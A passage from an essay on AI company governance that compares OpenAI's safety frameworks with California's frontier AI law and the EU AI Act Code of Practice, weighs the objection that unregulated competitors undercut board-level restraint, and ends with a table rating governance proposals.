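Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities, and to have outsiders help test its models and safeguards. The newer framework omits the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. Stanford Law School's *California’s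 “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the Californian law foundational but limited, and questions whether rules centered on disclosure adequately address catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can comply by following a voluntary code or by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

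Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to define who at every level is responsible for serious risks, give those people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the top level as the management body in its supervisory role, or another independent body such as a council or board. In an American company this would normally be the board of directors. The code leaves the choice of board members to national company law, so a board can satisfy the requirement whether investors or a trust elect it.

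The European Commission's code is stricter than California's law about the decision to go ahead with a model. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to make that decision, while California requires companies to describe how they review the risks before they deploy a model. The code also normally requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days, and several of its categories of incident require death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would fit the European definition more easily, although the five days would have started only when OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

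### Competitors without guardians

Fried and Reiter's most general objection applies to every proposal that reforms only OpenAI and Anthropic. If guardians at one or two companies turn down profitable but harmful business, competitors without guardians will rush to take it.

Suppose guardians block a product that would do $5 billion of harm to the public, and there is an 80 percent chance that a competitor will sell something equivalent. The expected harm falls only from $5 billion to

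0.8 × $5 billion = $4 billion,

while the guardians' investors lose all of their profit. If the competitor is less careful and its version does 50 percent more harm, the public is worse off than if the guardians had done nothing:

0.8 × $7.5 billion = $6 billion.

Fried and Reiter name Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, among the companies that have caught up with OpenAI or may have passed it. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks without granting it, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way, and Musk controls SpaceX. xAI began as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. All three companies have the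 money and computing power to replace a product that OpenAI or Anthropic withholds, and no outside guardian could stop them.

Anthropic has treated competition as a reason for less restraint. Fried and Reiter cite a report that when the company relaxed its safety policy in February 2026, it said it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

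Two smaller laboratories complicate the argument. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That gives up more short-term profit than the guardians of OpenAI or Anthropic are known to have required, and investors still provided billions of dollars. Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, is a PBC, and according to press reports in 2025, her vote on its board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. A founder with that much control can turn down harmful business without a guardian. But no outsider can hold the founder to that choice, and one company's restraint doesn't prevent Google or Meta from selling.

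The objection is strongest for products that competitors can quickly copy, and it hardly applies to harm from a company's own carelessness. If OpenAI's safety committee had stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, no competitor would have run them instead. Delay can also be useful when competitors are behind. If the nearest one needs six months to catch up, guardians who hold back a model give everyone else up to six months to prepare.

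Voluntary restraint can also spread through the law. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, then required all large developers to do so. Anthropic had published one of the first in 2023. Managers seem to have started the practice, so it is little evidence that guardians are effective, but it shows that a few companies can influence what the law later requires of their competitors.

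Binding law addresses Fried and Reiter's objection better than any change to a single board, because it covers Alphabet and Meta as well as Anthropic. Investors might prefer it too, since a company loses fewer customers by taking a precaution when its competitors must also take it. But a laboratory that sells nothing would fall below California's revenue threshold and be exempt from the main duties, however powerful its models, and American officials may be unable to enforce the law against a developer abroad.

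### The proposals against the two failures

| Proposal | If the board does too little for the mission | If the board does too much and harms investors |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by a supermajority of investors | Makes it worse | Helps, if founders can't block the vote |
| Consent of a director whom investors elect | Makes it worse | Helps with the decisions it covers |
| Fixed terms | Little effect | Helps slowly, if someone else chooses the successors |
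| Advance notice | May make it worse | Helps, except in emergencies |
| Capped returns | Helps once investors are near the cap | No protection |
| Debt that penalizes abandoning the mission | Helps, if anyone will lend | No protection |
| A charter that puts the mission first | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Separate nonprofit and company boards | Helps | May make it worse if directors know too little about the business |
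| Published agreements and powers | Helps outsiders notice | Helps investors set a price |
| Pay unrelated to the share price | Helps | Little effect |
| Independent audits | Help, if auditors have full access | Help, if guardians need an outside opinion |
| Standing for an outside body | Helps | May make it worse |
| Stronger attorney general oversight | Helps at OpenAI, if officials are willing | Little effect |
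| Public directors or a golden share | Depends on what the government wants | Depends on what the government wants |
| Binding safety law | Helps, including at competitors | Helps somewhat, by leaving less for guardians to decide |
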